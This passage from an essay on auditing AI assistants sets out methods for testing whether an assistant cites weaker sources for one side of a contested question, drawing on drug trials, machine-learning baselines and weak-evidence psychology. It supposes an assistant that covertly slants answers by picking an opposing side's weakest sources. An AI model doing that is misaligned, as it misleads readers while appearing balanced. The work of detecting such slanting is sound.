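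Both measures also change when every source for a stance is weaker by the same amount. If each B source scored 30 points less, the weakest two would score 10 and 1, and the IGF-Ratio for citing them would fall from 0.34 to 0.02, but the best-source gap would still be 50. An auditor therefore shouldn't compare raw fairness scores for A and B when the research on one side is poorer. It is safer to count how many possible selections from each pool would have scored as low as the one cited. The weakest pair has the lowest IGF-Aggregated of the 28 possible B pairs before and after the subtraction.

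The same check corrects for the number of citations. An assistant that picks two of eight sources at random has a 25% chance of including the best one, as does an assistant that picks three of twelve. If it picked six of twelve for A, the chance would rise to 50%, and A's best source would appear more often even without favouritism.

### What the fairness measures were built for

Yang and colleagues studied an unintended effect of diversity quotas. In their introductory example, twelve people apply for four places on a committee, which must have two men, two women and at least one White, one Black and one Asian member. The committee with the highest total score, 373, includes the two best men, who are also the two best White candidates. But it leaves out the two best women, the two best Black candidates and the two best Asian candidates. A committee scoring 372 would have included the best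 woman and one of the two best Black candidates.

The researchers then looked for the effect in two real datasets. The first covered 5,110 people from an American survey of medical spending, ranked by their number of trips for medical care. The researchers selected between 20 and 100 of these people, with quotas for eight racial groups and two age groups. The second covered 51 university computer science departments, ranked by number of publications, with quotas for size and region.

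In the medical data, some groups scored below 0.1 on both fairness measures while others scored very high. Young people and American Indians did worst. Yang and colleagues then added constraints that raised the lowest group's fairness score as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. In the medical data, the quotas alone had lowered the total score by 28–34% from its highest possible value, and the extra constraints lowered it by another 1–7%. For the departments, the reductions were 11–20% and 0–9%.

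Their explanation doesn't directly apply to citations. The effect arose because one person could fill two quotas at once. Selecting a low-scoring young American Indian freed a place for a high scorer from another group, which raised the total. With only one set of groups, the highest-scoring selection consists of the top scorers from each. A source has one stance on a question, so a stance quota alone would not lead an assistant selecting for the strongest sources to cite weak ones for B.

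A second quota, however, could lower one side's IGF-Ratio even if nobody intends to weaken that side. Suppose the assistant must also cite at least one local newspaper, and the only local articles are the A source scoring 35 and the B source scoring 40. If it uses the A article, its best five sources total 92 + 88 + 35 + 90 + 84 = 389. If it uses the B article, they total 92 + 88 + 83 + 90 + 40 = 393. The assistant picks the second set, and B's IGF-Ratio falls to 40 ÷ 84 = 0.48 while A's stays at 1. Auditors and developers who add requirements for varied outlets, countries or languages should check whether the weak sources end up on one side.

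### Why the top score is usually too high

All four measures depend on extreme scores, and extreme scores are partly luck. Suppose 20 B sources are equally strong and the raters' errors follow a bell curve. On average, the highest-scoring source will look about 1.87 error standard deviations better than it is, or 15 points if the standard deviation is 8 points. An assistant that cites one of the 20 at random will therefore appear, on average, to have passed over a source 15 points better, although no better source exists.

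The exaggeration grows with the number of sources, from 1.42 standard deviations for eight equally strong sources to 1.63 for twelve and 2.25 for fifty. The side with more sources can therefore seem to have been hurt more by omissions. Averages avoid this problem because high and low errors tend to cancel out.

To correct for this, the auditor has the leading sources scored again before counting an omission. The auditor uses the first scores, and any nominations from advocates, only to decide which source to treat as the best for each stance. New raters who haven't seen the first scores then judge that source and the best one the assistant cited, along with a few others so they can't guess which is which. The auditor calculates the gap from the new scores alone. For the 20 equally strong sources, the new gap averages zero.

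The auditor has to choose the top source from the first-round scores, because choosing whichever source scores highest in the second round would bring the exaggeration back. The auditor may still choose the wrong source, and the new gap will then tend to be too small. Understating the gap is better than overstating it when the result may lead to an accusation.

Re-scoring removes the exaggeration, but the new scores are still noisy. If each has a standard error of 8 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 11. On a single question, the gap would therefore have to be at least about 19 points to be significant in a one-sided test. The weak-B assistant's gap of 50 is well above that. Detecting a gap of 6 would take about ten times as many ratings, but neither source is decisive if raters can hardly tell the two apart.

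### Drug trials with weak comparators

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A trial that follows every rule about randomisation and record-keeping can still mislead doctors if it compares a new drug with a poor alternative.

*The uncertainty principle and industry-sponsored research* (Djulbegovic, Lacevic and colleagues, 2000) examined 136 trials of treatments for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Of the trials funded by governments and non-profit organisations, 47% favoured the new treatment, compared with 74% of those funded wholly or partly by companies. The rest favoured the standard treatment. Yet the company-funded trials had a slightly higher average quality score, 2.94 against 2.4.

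In *Uncertainty in Medicine*, a 2001 interview in Oncology News International, Benjamin Djulbegovic said that company-funded studies had matched or beaten publicly funded ones on every quality criterion his team analysed, but had more often compared the new drug with a placebo or no treatment. He thought this was because regulators pressed sponsors hard on technical matters but didn't require them to show real uncertainty about which treatment was better. A stance-balance audit leaves the same gap because it checks the mix of stances but not the strength of the opposing sources.

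A weak comparator can be harder to spot than a placebo. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another, 33 of them sponsored by companies. The researchers hid the drug names and doses in 30 abstracts from sponsored trials. Two physicians then judged which drug each abstract favoured, and in 27 they picked the sponsor's. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions when rival companies paid for them.

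Doses were one possible reason. Some competitors' trials allowed up to 12 mg of risperidone a day, well above the recommended 4 mg, which could make the drug less effective and harder to tolerate. Others capped olanzapine at 15 mg and so excluded its most effective dose. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics*, which later combined 78 studies with 13,558 participants, found that clozapine at doses above 400 mg was more effective than risperidone. Several trials gave patients less than that on average, so they could easily have missed the difference.

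Heres and colleagues stress that they had no proof that these choices changed the results, and that getting proof would require repeating each trial without the suspected flaw. As a safeguard, they proposed asking the rival manufacturer what dose of its own drug the trial should use. An audit can apply the same idea by asking each side's advocates to name their best sources.

*Controlled trials are for reducing uncertainties about the relative merits*, a 2012 commentary by Howard Mann and Djulbegovic for the James Lind Library, points out that no mathematical rule can pick the right comparator. They recommend basing the choice on a systematic review of the existing evidence. They report that 81 of 102 recent trials of one class of arthritis drugs used placebos, often for patients whom an existing treatment might have helped.

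Researchers now check clinical trial comparators against published guidelines. In *Use of suboptimal control arms in randomized clinical trials* (2023), Zhang, Chen and colleagues examined 453 late-stage cancer drug trials in China. They called a comparator suboptimal if guidelines published before the trial's approval didn't recommend it, or recommended something else more strongly. Sixty trials (13%) had suboptimal comparators. Two researchers independently matched the trials to the guidelines and initially agreed on 430 of the 453. An auditor can't expect such close agreement, because nobody publishes an official list of the best sources on congestion charges, but fixing the list in advance has the same benefit.

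All twelve published trials with a suboptimal comparator reported success, compared with 78 of the other 93 (84%). The difference could easily be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that weak comparators produced the good results.

A more recent study, *Comparator choice in clinical trials of cancer drugs and recommendation categories* (Glaus, Meier and colleagues, 2026), looked at what happens when experts later grade the evidence. It covered 110 uses of cancer drugs that American regulators approved between 2010 and 2024. For 35 of them (32%), companies had tested the drug against an inappropriate comparator in at least one group of patients. The researchers relied on a German public body's list of suitable comparators, so their figure isn't directly comparable with the 13% from China.

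They then checked how often a widely used set of American guidelines put each treatment in its top category. The average was 46% for treatments with an appropriate comparator, 40% for those with an inappropriate one and 3% for those with none. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the first two averages ran from −11 to 25 percentage points, so the guidelines may rate treatments somewhat lower for an inappropriate comparator, but they clearly rate them much lower for a missing one.

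### Machine-learning papers with weak baselines

In machine learning, a baseline is an existing method that researchers compare with their new one. Weak baselines were common in early research that used machine learning to solve partial differential equations, which describe, for example, the flow of air and water. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers from before April 2023 that compared the speed of machine-learning solvers with that of conventional methods. They judged that 60 of the 76 papers claiming to beat a conventional method (79%) had used a weak baseline.

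McGreivy and Hakim applied two rules. Both methods should be equally accurate or take equally long, since almost any conventional solver runs faster if it can be less precise. The conventional method should also be efficient for that equation. Papers that followed both rules tended to report smaller improvements.

McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the results with stronger baselines, and the conventional method did better in seven. Two solvers had been reported as a thousand times faster than the conventional method. Against the stronger baselines, one was seven times faster and the other was ten times slower. The ten results came mostly from highly cited papers on simple problems, so we can't infer from them how many of the other 66 claims would fail. McGreivy and Hakim blame a lack of specialist knowledge as well as incentives to report success. Someone who doesn't know the conventional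 methods well can choose a weak one without meaning to mislead, much as an assistant with a poor search tool can miss B's best study.

*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) later found similar problems in papers on machine learning for networks of connected items. In 67.1% of them, at least one baseline result was significantly worse than one already published for the same method in another paper. The share was lower for a group of tests with a manually maintained leaderboard, where researchers could easily look up the best results. But a paper with many baselines is counted even if only one result is poor, and the best published figure is partly luck, as is the top score in a source pool. At most 29.6% of individual results fell short on any test.

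*Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) tried a different remedy: it had language models build simple competitors for published deep-learning methods. On 12 of 36 tasks, the simple method did at least as well as the published one. An auditor could likewise have a separate search tool look only for the strongest sources for B, then add them to the pool. If blinded raters judged the tool's sources better than the assistant's on a third of questions, that would show that better sources were available.

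### Choosing between this test and the percentile test

The percentile test is usually better for detecting a general slant across many questions because it uses the rank of every citation. Suppose an assistant cites one B source per question and always picks the weaker of two different sources drawn from a pool of eight. It will never cite the best source in the pool, but a random draw would also miss that source seven times in eight. The auditor would need 23 misses in a row to get a p-value below 0.05, but only about 16 citations with the percentile test. In a pool of 20, the auditor would need 59 misses, but no more than 23 citations with the percentile test. The percentile test is also safer when the top sources have similar scores, because the auditor can't be confident which is best.

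The strongest-source comparison is better when one source is much stronger than the rest, or when the auditor cares about a particular question, such as whether a vaccine is safe. It also helps when an assistant cites most of a small pool of sources. In Hagar's experiment, some models cited about seven of ten sources, so their average percentiles could not vary much. An assistant that cites seven of ten at random will miss the best one only 30% of the time. If an assistant that cites seven of ten misses the best source on three questions in a row, the p-value is 0.3³, or 0.027.

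If an audit will decide whether a company can release or sell an assistant, the auditor should run both tests, each at a significance threshold of 0.025, to keep the overall false alarm rate at 5% or less. I would report the re-scored best-source gap together with IGF-Aggregated, because an assistant that cited B's best study and B's worst blog post would pass on the gap alone.

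## Testing what the cited sources do to readers

The percentile test and the strongest-source comparison show whether an assistant chose weak sources for B, but not whether the choice changes what readers believe. The weak-B assistant still gives two reasons for B, though poor ones, so its citations might make readers slightly more favourable to B. They might also turn readers against B more than citing nothing for it would have. Psychologists have seen weak arguments have both effects, and an auditor can run an experiment to find out which effect a particular assistant's citations have.

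### When weak support backfires

*When good evidence goes bad* (2011) reports five experiments by the Brown University psychologists Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman on what they called the weak evidence effect. In one question, as the university describes it, participants read that widespread use of hybrid and electric cars could reduce carbon emissions, then judged how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Some also read that the Senate had passed a bill giving buyers of hybrids a $250 tax credit. Those participants gave lower estimates, even though other people who saw only the sentence about the tax credit said it made the outcome more likely.

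In *Perceiving Speaker's Certainty*, Fang and Li (2025) describe another question from the same research. Participants estimated the chance that Afghanistan would have a stable government in five years, from 0 (impossible) to 100 (definite). Their estimates were much lower if they had just read that the European Union had pledged 9,000 troops.

The effect also appeared when money was at stake. Before the 2010 US elections, participants could take $10 for certain or $30 if the Republicans won the House of Representatives. The gamble paid more on average if the chance of a Republican win was above one in three. Some participants first read a piece of weak evidence for a Republican win, that the Denver Post had endorsed the Republican candidate in one close Colorado race (quoted in New Hampshire Public Radio, 2013). They were less likely to gamble than participants who read nothing.

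Fernbach and his co-authors think people concentrate on the cause they have just read about and forget the others. Someone who reads about a $250 tax credit asks whether $250 would persuade many drivers, and stops thinking about petrol prices or better batteries. People who aren't told about the tax credit think of their own reasons, which are usually more convincing. Sloman suggested that a speaker could use this to undermine an opponent by emphasizing the opponent's weakest argument.

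If this explanation is right, the effect may depend on the kind of question. An earlier paper, *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that medical professionals and students overlooked alternative causes when predicting an effect, but not when working back from an effect to its cause. Weak sources for B might therefore do more damage when readers are predicting how a proposed congestion charge will affect shops than when the charge already exists and they are working out why sales fell.

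### What a missing argument implies

Another explanation is that readers notice what the writer left out. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, describe a maths teacher whose reference for a university applicant says only that he is punctual and polite. The teacher must know whether the applicant is good at maths and would presumably have said so if he were, so the reader concludes that he probably isn't.

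Harris and colleagues express this with Bayes' theorem. A source can state that a hypothesis $h$ is true, state that it is false, or say nothing about it, which they call $n$. The probability that $h$ is false, given that the source said nothing, is:

$$P(\neg h\mid n)=\frac{P(n\mid\neg h)\,P(\neg h)}{P(n)}$$

A source's silence is evidence against $h$ whenever the source would be more likely to stay silent if $h$ were false than if it were true, that is, when $P(n\mid h)<P(n\mid\neg h)$. If the source is equally likely to stay silent either way, its silence is not evidence for or against $h$.

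Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that B is right about the congestion charge, and the assistant cites B's two weakest sources but no careful study. The reader expects the assistant to fail to cite a careful study for B 20% of the time if B is right and 70% of the time if B is wrong. The lack of a careful study therefore lowers the reader's belief in B to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.7) = 22%. If the weak sources multiply the odds for B by 1.2, that belief rises to 26%. But if the reader thinks the assistant searches badly and would fail to cite a careful study 60% of the time whether or not B is right, only the weak sources affect the reader's belief, which rises from 50% to 55%.

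This account also explains how citing weak sources for B could hurt B more than citing none. If an answer cites nothing for B, the reader may assume that the assistant never looked. If it cites two weak sources, the reader can tell that the assistant did look, and may take the lack of a good source as stronger evidence against B.

Harris and colleagues tested their account on 95 students, who rated from 0 to 100 whether an applicant should get a place to study mathematics. Some then read that he was punctual and always did his best to look smart. The remark lowered their ratings when it came from his maths teacher but had no reliable effect when it came from a tutor who met him once a term. When the teacher first praised his mathematical ability, the remark about punctuality raised the ratings.

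The students also estimated how likely the teacher or tutor would be to mention mathematical ability if the applicant had it and if he didn't. Ratings calculated from these estimates using Bayes' theorem correlated at 0.43 with the actual ratings. This supports the account, but the students gave their estimates after rating the applicant, so some may have chosen estimates that justified their ratings.

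### The Stick Contest

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested more directly whether the effect depends on what people expect a speaker to show. In their model, a listener works out what evidence a speaker would have chosen in each possible situation:

$$P_L(w\mid u)\propto P_S(u\mid w,w^*)\,P(w)$$

$$P_S(u\mid w,w^*)\propto\exp\{\alpha\,[\ln P_0(w\mid u)+\beta\ln P_0(w^*\mid u)]\}$$

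Here $w$ is the true situation, $u$ is the evidence the speaker shows, and $w^*$ is the conclusion the speaker wants. $P_0$ is the belief of a listener who takes evidence at face value. The first term in the brackets rewards the speaker for informing the listener, and the second for persuading them. The weight on persuasion is $\beta$, and $\alpha$ is how reliably the speaker picks the highest-scoring evidence.

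In the Stick Contest, two contestants can see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long. A judge can't see them and has to decide whether their average length is more than five inches. The "long" contestant wins if the judge says it is, and the other wins if the judge says it isn't. Each may show the judge one stick. Every stick is equally informative about the set, so only the persuasion term affects the choice. If $\beta$ is 0, the contestant picks a stick at random. As $\beta$ increases, the "long" contestant becomes more likely to show the longest stick.

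Suppose the "long" contestant shows a six-inch stick, and each stick was equally likely to be any length from one to nine inches. If the contestant picked the stick at random, the chance that the five sticks average more than five inches is 58%, so the stick is weak evidence for a long average. If the contestant always shows the longest stick, the other four must be shorter than six inches. The chance then falls to 1 in 24, or 4%, so the same stick is strong evidence against a long average.

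Barnett and colleagues recruited 804 people online and analysed the answers of 723. The participants first imagined being a contestant with sticks of 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches and said which one each contestant would show. Then, as judges, they saw one stick and gave a verdict from 0 to 100, where 50 was neutral.

Barnett and colleagues found that about 67% of participants expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When these participants saw a weak one, such as a six-inch stick from the "long" contestant, their belief in that contestant's side fell to an average of 34.7. The same evidence didn't backfire for the other 33%, whose belief averaged 50.1.

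The experiment doesn't prove that expectations caused the difference, because Barnett and colleagues measured what people expected but didn't change it. People who paid little attention might have guessed badly as contestants and then given neutral verdicts as judges. The researchers tried to rule this out with attention checks and written explanations. They suggest training participants on speakers who tend to show stronger or weaker evidence first.

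They also compared their model with one in which people have a minimum standard for evidence and count anything below it against the speaker. Their model fitted better when it accounted for each participant's expectations, with a score of −16.4 against −13.3 (lower is better). The standard errors were above 9, so the gap between the two groups of judges is stronger evidence for their account.

Fernbach and his co-authors had considered the explanation that weak evidence implies the absence of stronger evidence. According to their abstract, reproduced in the forum post *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, their second experiment ruled it out. Barnett and colleagues reply that the explanations are compatible. In the policy questions, nobody was obviously arguing a case, so participants had less reason to expect to see the best evidence. The Stick Contest produced a similar backfire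 in a very different task, which makes the effect more credible, but it didn't repeat the original policy questions.

### Do weak sources spoil strong ones?

An assistant may cite B's best study and worst blog post together. People who add up arguments will find this pair slightly more convincing than the study alone, and people who average them will find it less convincing. Psychologists call the second result the dilution effect. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* reports that many studies have found it, including studies of legal and social judgements.

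Obermaier and Koch (2024), in *The paradox of argument strength*, found both patterns. In two of their experiments, people read a politician's case for a building project and rated the project from 1 to 5:

| Arguments | Renovating a cultural center | Rerouting a railway |
|---|---|---|
| One strong | 3.88 | 3.75 |
| Three weak | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| One strong and three weak | 4.22 | 3.47 |

The weak arguments helped the strong one in the first experiment and weakened it in the second. Obermaier and Koch suspect that the first set of weak arguments wasn't weak enough. Participants rated them only 0.78 points below the strong argument, compared with 1.31 points in the railway experiment. In a later experiment on health check-ups, moderately strong arguments made a strong one more persuasive and weak arguments made it less so.

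In both experiments, three weak arguments were less persuasive than one strong argument, which is the most relevant comparison for the weak-B assistant. Neither experiment included people who read no arguments, so we can't tell whether the weak arguments left readers less persuaded than no arguments would have.

A strong source can also lose its force if readers find another explanation for it. Bhui and Gershman (2020), in *Paradoxical Effects of Persuasive Messages*, asked people about a fictional car rental company whose slogan said it was second best and therefore worked harder. The slogan attracted more people when they knew that richer companies could advertise more, because advertising could then explain the leader's popularity. When participants read instead that both companies advertised about equally, the share who said the slogan made them likelier to choose the company was 10 percentage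 points lower. Readers might similarly dismiss A's best study if a retailers' association paid for it.

### Weakened arguments and rebuttals

Weak sources might also affect how readers respond to better ones later. In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people can be inoculated against persuasion: after reading weakened arguments against something they believe, along with rebuttals, they resist a stronger attack. In a 2010 meta-analysis, John Banas and Stephen Rains found that people who received such a treatment were about 0.43 standard deviations more resistant to later persuasion than people who received none.

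A reader who has seen the weak-B assistant dismiss a blog post might therefore be less open a week later to a careful study supporting B. Most inoculation experiments include an explicit rebuttal and often a warning that an attack is coming, so their results may not apply to an assistant that only links to a weak source.

Research on two-sided messages, which mention arguments against the speaker's own position, also suggests that rebuttal matters. In Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis, two-sided messages were slightly more persuasive than messages that gave only the speaker's side if they rebutted the opposing arguments (a correlation of about 0.08, or 0.15 standard deviations), and slightly less persuasive if they didn't (about −0.05, or −0.10 standard deviations).

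An assistant that cited only A's sources would fail a stance-mix audit. These results suggest that if the developer then trained it to cite two B sources, and it chose weak ones and rebutted them, the new answer might pass while persuading more readers of A than the old one did. However, the average effect is small, and the speakers in these studies were openly arguing a case, which an assistant usually isn't.

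### Do readers expect an assistant to show the best sources?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether readers expect an AI assistant to cite each side's best sources. Readers who think it searches the whole web and picks the best evidence should take two weak sources for side B as a sign that B has nothing better. Readers who think it cites whatever comes up first should infer little about B from the absence of a stronger study.

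The two models of missing evidence also differ on whether weak evidence from a neutral assistant can backfire. In Barnett and colleagues' model, weak evidence backfires only if the listener believes that the speaker wants to persuade. In Harris and colleagues' account, it backfires whenever a well-informed source would probably have mentioned better evidence if it existed. A reader who trusts the assistant to be fair and thorough might therefore be misled more than one who suspects it of bias.

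An auditor could adapt the first part of the Stick Contest to find out which sources readers expect the assistant to cite. Readers would see short descriptions of five B sources, from a careful sales study to an unsigned blog post, and pick the two they would expect it to cite. To test whether expectations matter, the auditor could then randomly tell some readers that the assistant looks for the strongest evidence on each side and others that it cites the first relevant pages it finds. If weak B sources lowered readers' opinion of B more in the first group, the expectation of strong evidence would be part of the cause.

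### Replacing the weak sources

In a source-replacement experiment, the auditor compares the assistant's answer with a version that cites better sources for the disfavoured stance. For the weak-B assistant, the auditor would replace the B sources scoring 40 and 31 with those scoring 90 and 84, and leave the A sources and everything written about them unchanged.

When the links change, an editor also has to rewrite the sentences that describe what the weak sources found, so that they match the new sources. The editor should rewrite the sentences about the original B sources too, or the new version might persuade more people because the editor writes better than the assistant. The two rewritten passages should have the same length and position in the answer, and someone who doesn't know the purpose of the experiment should check that they sound equally confident.

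The auditor then randomly shows each reader one version and asks how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that the charge harms shops. The number of readers needed for each version is:

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.842)^2}{d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the difference between the two groups' average opinions, in standard deviations. As in the percentile test, the other two numbers set the false alarm rate at 5% and the power at 80%. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the auditor needs about 393 readers per group. That difference is 5 points if opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points.

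As a rough guide, Obermaier and Koch found a difference between one strong argument and three weak ones of 0.45 standard deviations in their first experiment and 1.14 in their second. Detecting differences of those sizes would take 78 and 13 readers per group, respectively. But their participants read only one side. The effect could be smaller in an assistant's answer, where readers would see A's strong sources alongside B's and might skim. Large replication projects in the social sciences have also found effects about half as large as the originals on average. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,570 readers per group.

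Asking readers for their opinions before they see the answer means the test needs fewer readers. If the opinions before and after have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first opinion cuts the number needed from 393 to about 200. But some readers may stick to their first opinion to appear consistent.

A result about one congestion charge doesn't establish a general pattern. If the effect averages 0.2 standard deviations but varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.2, the auditor could use 30 questions with 18 readers per version of each, for a total of 540 readers per version. With ten questions, the auditor would need 1,830 readers per version. With seven, no number of readers would be enough, because the effect varies too much between questions to estimate its average reliably from so few.

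A third version that cites no sources for B would test whether weak support is worse than none. If readers think better of B after reading that version than after the original, the weak sources have hurt B's case. The developer still shouldn't remove B from the answer, because the version with B's best sources would inform readers better than either of the other two.

### Letting advocates argue from the sources

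Ordinary readers may not read the sources closely enough to notice that better ones are missing. In an advocate test, the auditor gives the sources to people or AI systems that will make full use of them. One advocate argues for A and another for B, and judges decide which side has the better case.

Each question needs two debates. In the first, the advocates may use only the sources that the assistant cited. In the second, they may use only the strongest sources in the pool, and each side gets as many as it had in the first. For the weak-B assistant, A's advocate would have the same three sources in both debates, while B's advocate would have the 40 and the 31 in the first and the 90 and the 84 in the second. Each judge sees one debate and doesn't know which set of sources the advocates had.

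The result is the difference between the two debates in the share of judges who choose B. If 30% choose B in the first and 50% in the second, the assistant's selection of sources lowered B's share by 20 percentage points. About 91 judges per debate would be enough to detect a difference that large. B doesn't have to win half the time, because it may have the weaker case even with its best sources. The test also checks the strength scores, since a source that raters overvalued should be of little use to an advocate.

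Some advocates are more skilful than others, so each should argue both sides in different debates. The auditor also has to stop them from using outside knowledge. An AI advocate for B might remember the careful sales study from its training and repeat the findings, even though it was given only the blog post. Someone should check each factual claim against the permitted sources and remove unsupported claims before the judges read the debate.

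Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) present evidence that debate helps judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They asked 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds and the judge could question them. In another 448, a single copy argued for an answer that had a 50% chance of being correct.

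Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views gained most from hearing two sides, finishing at 71.1% with debate and 55.9% with one adviser. Sceptical judges finished at 69.0% with debate and 64.3% with one adviser, a difference that was not statistically significant. Judges with mainstream views also switched from a correct answer to a wrong one less often with debate, in 8.6% of sessions compared with 22.9% with one adviser.

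The comparison favors debate because the single adviser was wrong half the time by design. It doesn't show that debate is better than a balanced written answer, which is what an assistant is supposed to provide. Rahman and colleagues also gave the debaters relevant sources but didn't vary their quality, so it is still unknown whether judges can tell when one advocate has worse sources.

An auditor could save money by using AI judges. In the same study, GPT-4o judges with no special instructions were right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about the same as people. Judges that imitated the participants' backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% when the debaters also knew those details. But AI judges agreed with the human judge of the same debate only about two-thirds of the time. An auditor who wants to know how people would decide still needs human judges for at least a sample of the debates.

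*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) is less encouraging. It found that how debaters present their arguments can shift human judges' decisions towards either side, whether or not that side is right.

### What these experiments cost and what they can't show

Both experiments take more money or time than scoring sources. Barnett and colleagues paid each participant $1.40 for a task of five to seven minutes. At that rate, 786 readers would cost about $1,100 for a single question, not including payment for writing the replacement passages. Each debate session in Rahman and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes, so 182 judges would need about 33 hours in total. It makes sense to run the quicker, cheaper tests first and use these experiments only when those tests reveal a gap.

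Many readers never open the links. If the auditor changed only the links and one reader in ten opened them, an effect of 0.5 standard deviations on those who did would average only 0.05 across all readers. Detecting that would take about 6,300 readers per group. Rewriting the text as well makes the test more realistic, because most readers learn about a source from the assistant's description of it. The advocate test avoids the problem by making someone read the sources, but that also means it can't measure how much harm ordinary readers suffer.

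A small effect on readers therefore doesn't show that the assistant chose its sources fairly. Users' preferences between answers were not significantly associated with the quality of the news outlets cited, so readers may also not react when the assistant leaves out B's best study. A journalist or councillor who follows the links and relies on those sources could still reach the wrong conclusion.

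A large effect also doesn't show which side is right. Better sources might persuade more people of a false claim, and a café owner's moving story might win more support for B than a careful analysis of sales. If replacing the story with the analysis made readers less favourable to B, the assistant would seem to have helped B by citing the weaker source. The auditor can include questions with well-established answers and check whether the replacement sources make readers more accurate. On open questions, the experiment can measure how far the choice of sources moved readers' opinions, but the auditor still needs the strength scores to judge whether the assistant chose badly.

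## Finding out why one side's sources are weaker

An auditor who has confirmed that an assistant cites weaker sources for B than for A still doesn't know what to fix. Retraining the assistant won't help if B's best study of shop sales is behind a paywall, and paying for access won't help if the assistant read the study but cited a blog post instead.

A gap in source quality between two sides is rarely enough to show what caused it. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) tested three models on factual political questions about the United States and Japan and found that answers about ruling parties relied less on primary sources than answers about opposition parties did. The models may have treated the parties differently, or journalists may write more about governing parties, leaving less room among the citations for the parties' own pages.

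### Six possible causes

| Possible cause | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Paywalls or licences block B's best outlets | The assistant cites the same sources once it can read open copies |
| The search tool ranks B's best sources low | The assistant can open them, but its searches don't return them |
| Language or date limits | The missing sources share a language or period, and searching for that language or period finds them |
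| Preference for certain outlet names | When the auditor swaps the names on two documents, the citations follow the names |
| Errors in stance labels or strength scores | The gap disappears when new raters repeat the work |
| Selection that tracks the stance | Strength still counts for less on one side when the documents are equally good and have random names, dates and positions |

Several of these causes can operate at once. The auditor's own errors are usually the easiest to rule out. The errors most likely to create a false gap affect cited and uncited sources differently. For example, if the assistant tends to cite plainly written council pages for side B and the raters undervalue plain writing, its side B citations will look weaker than they are.

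Language-model graders can also leave some sources unscored. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2024) asked eight models to rate news outlets, and the larger models more often declined because they had too little information. As with outlet ratings, the missing scores may mostly be for sources supporting one stance.

Publishers set their own access rules, so access problems can affect one side more than the other. Some news sites block the crawlers that AI companies use to collect web pages, and a memo on propaganda in AI citations by FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a survey of which sites do. To test whether access explains the weaker sources, the auditor can look for B sources that exist in both paywalled and open versions and check whether the assistant cites only the open ones.

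Assistants differ widely in the languages of the sources they cite. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reports that about a quarter of the domains cited by ChatGPT, Grok and Google's AI search had Chinese titles, compared with 59% for Doubao, 76% for Yuanbao and 94% for Wenxin. If the best research on one side were in Chinese, the same question could produce a gap in source quality on one assistant but not on another.

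### Locating the loss

Some developers and programming interfaces let an auditor see which pages a search returned. The auditor can then calculate the average percentile at each stage to see where B falls behind. Suppose the assistant can't open B's four best sources, and its search misses the one scoring 61 but returns those scoring 52, 40 and 31. It can open all twelve A sources, and its search returns them all.

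| Sources remaining | Average percentile for A | Average percentile for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Those the assistant can open | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Those its search returns | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.313 |
| Those it cites | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.75 |

Blocked access accounts for 0.25 of B's 0.375 shortfall. But more than half of the gap between the stances appears at the last stage, mainly because the assistant picked A's best sources. For B, it had only three possible pairs to choose from, so a random choice would have produced the weakest pair a third of the time. The auditor needs many questions to tell whether the assistant chooses badly for B or just has few sources to choose from.

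Assistants usually cite only a minority of the pages they find, so their selection could explain why one side's sources are weaker. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that assistants cited between 1.7% and 40% of the pages their searches returned, depending on the platform and set-up. They favoured pages from higher-ranked websites, which could hurt a side whose best work appears on small ones. Some citations came from the models' memory instead of the search, so the auditor should count those separately.

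Without a log, the auditor has only the displayed citations, and *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns that these are an incomplete record of what a system retrieved. The auditor can instead control what the assistant receives.

### The supplied-document test

In a supplied-document test, the auditor turns off search, gives the assistant a question and a fixed set of documents, and records which ones it cites. The simplest set has one strong and one weak document for each of A and B.

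The two strong documents must be equally strong, and so must the two weak ones. The auditor can ensure this by writing two versions of every document that differ only in which side they support, like the reversed passages used to check raters for bias. For each question, the auditor tosses a coin to decide which strong study supports A and which supports B, then does the same for the weak documents. Any remaining difference in quality should cancel out over many questions.

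The auditor also randomises each document's outlet name, date and list position, so that each stance gets the most respected name, the newest date and the top position about equally often. The documents should also match in length, layout and how closely their wording follows the question, because these can affect citations too.

Finally, the auditor asks for exactly one citation per stance. An assistant allowed to cite all four documents might do so, and then the test would not show which ones it prefers.

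The quantity of interest is how much more strength helps an A document than a B document:

$$I=(p_{A,\text{strong}}-p_{A,\text{weak}})-(p_{B,\text{strong}}-p_{B,\text{weak}})$$

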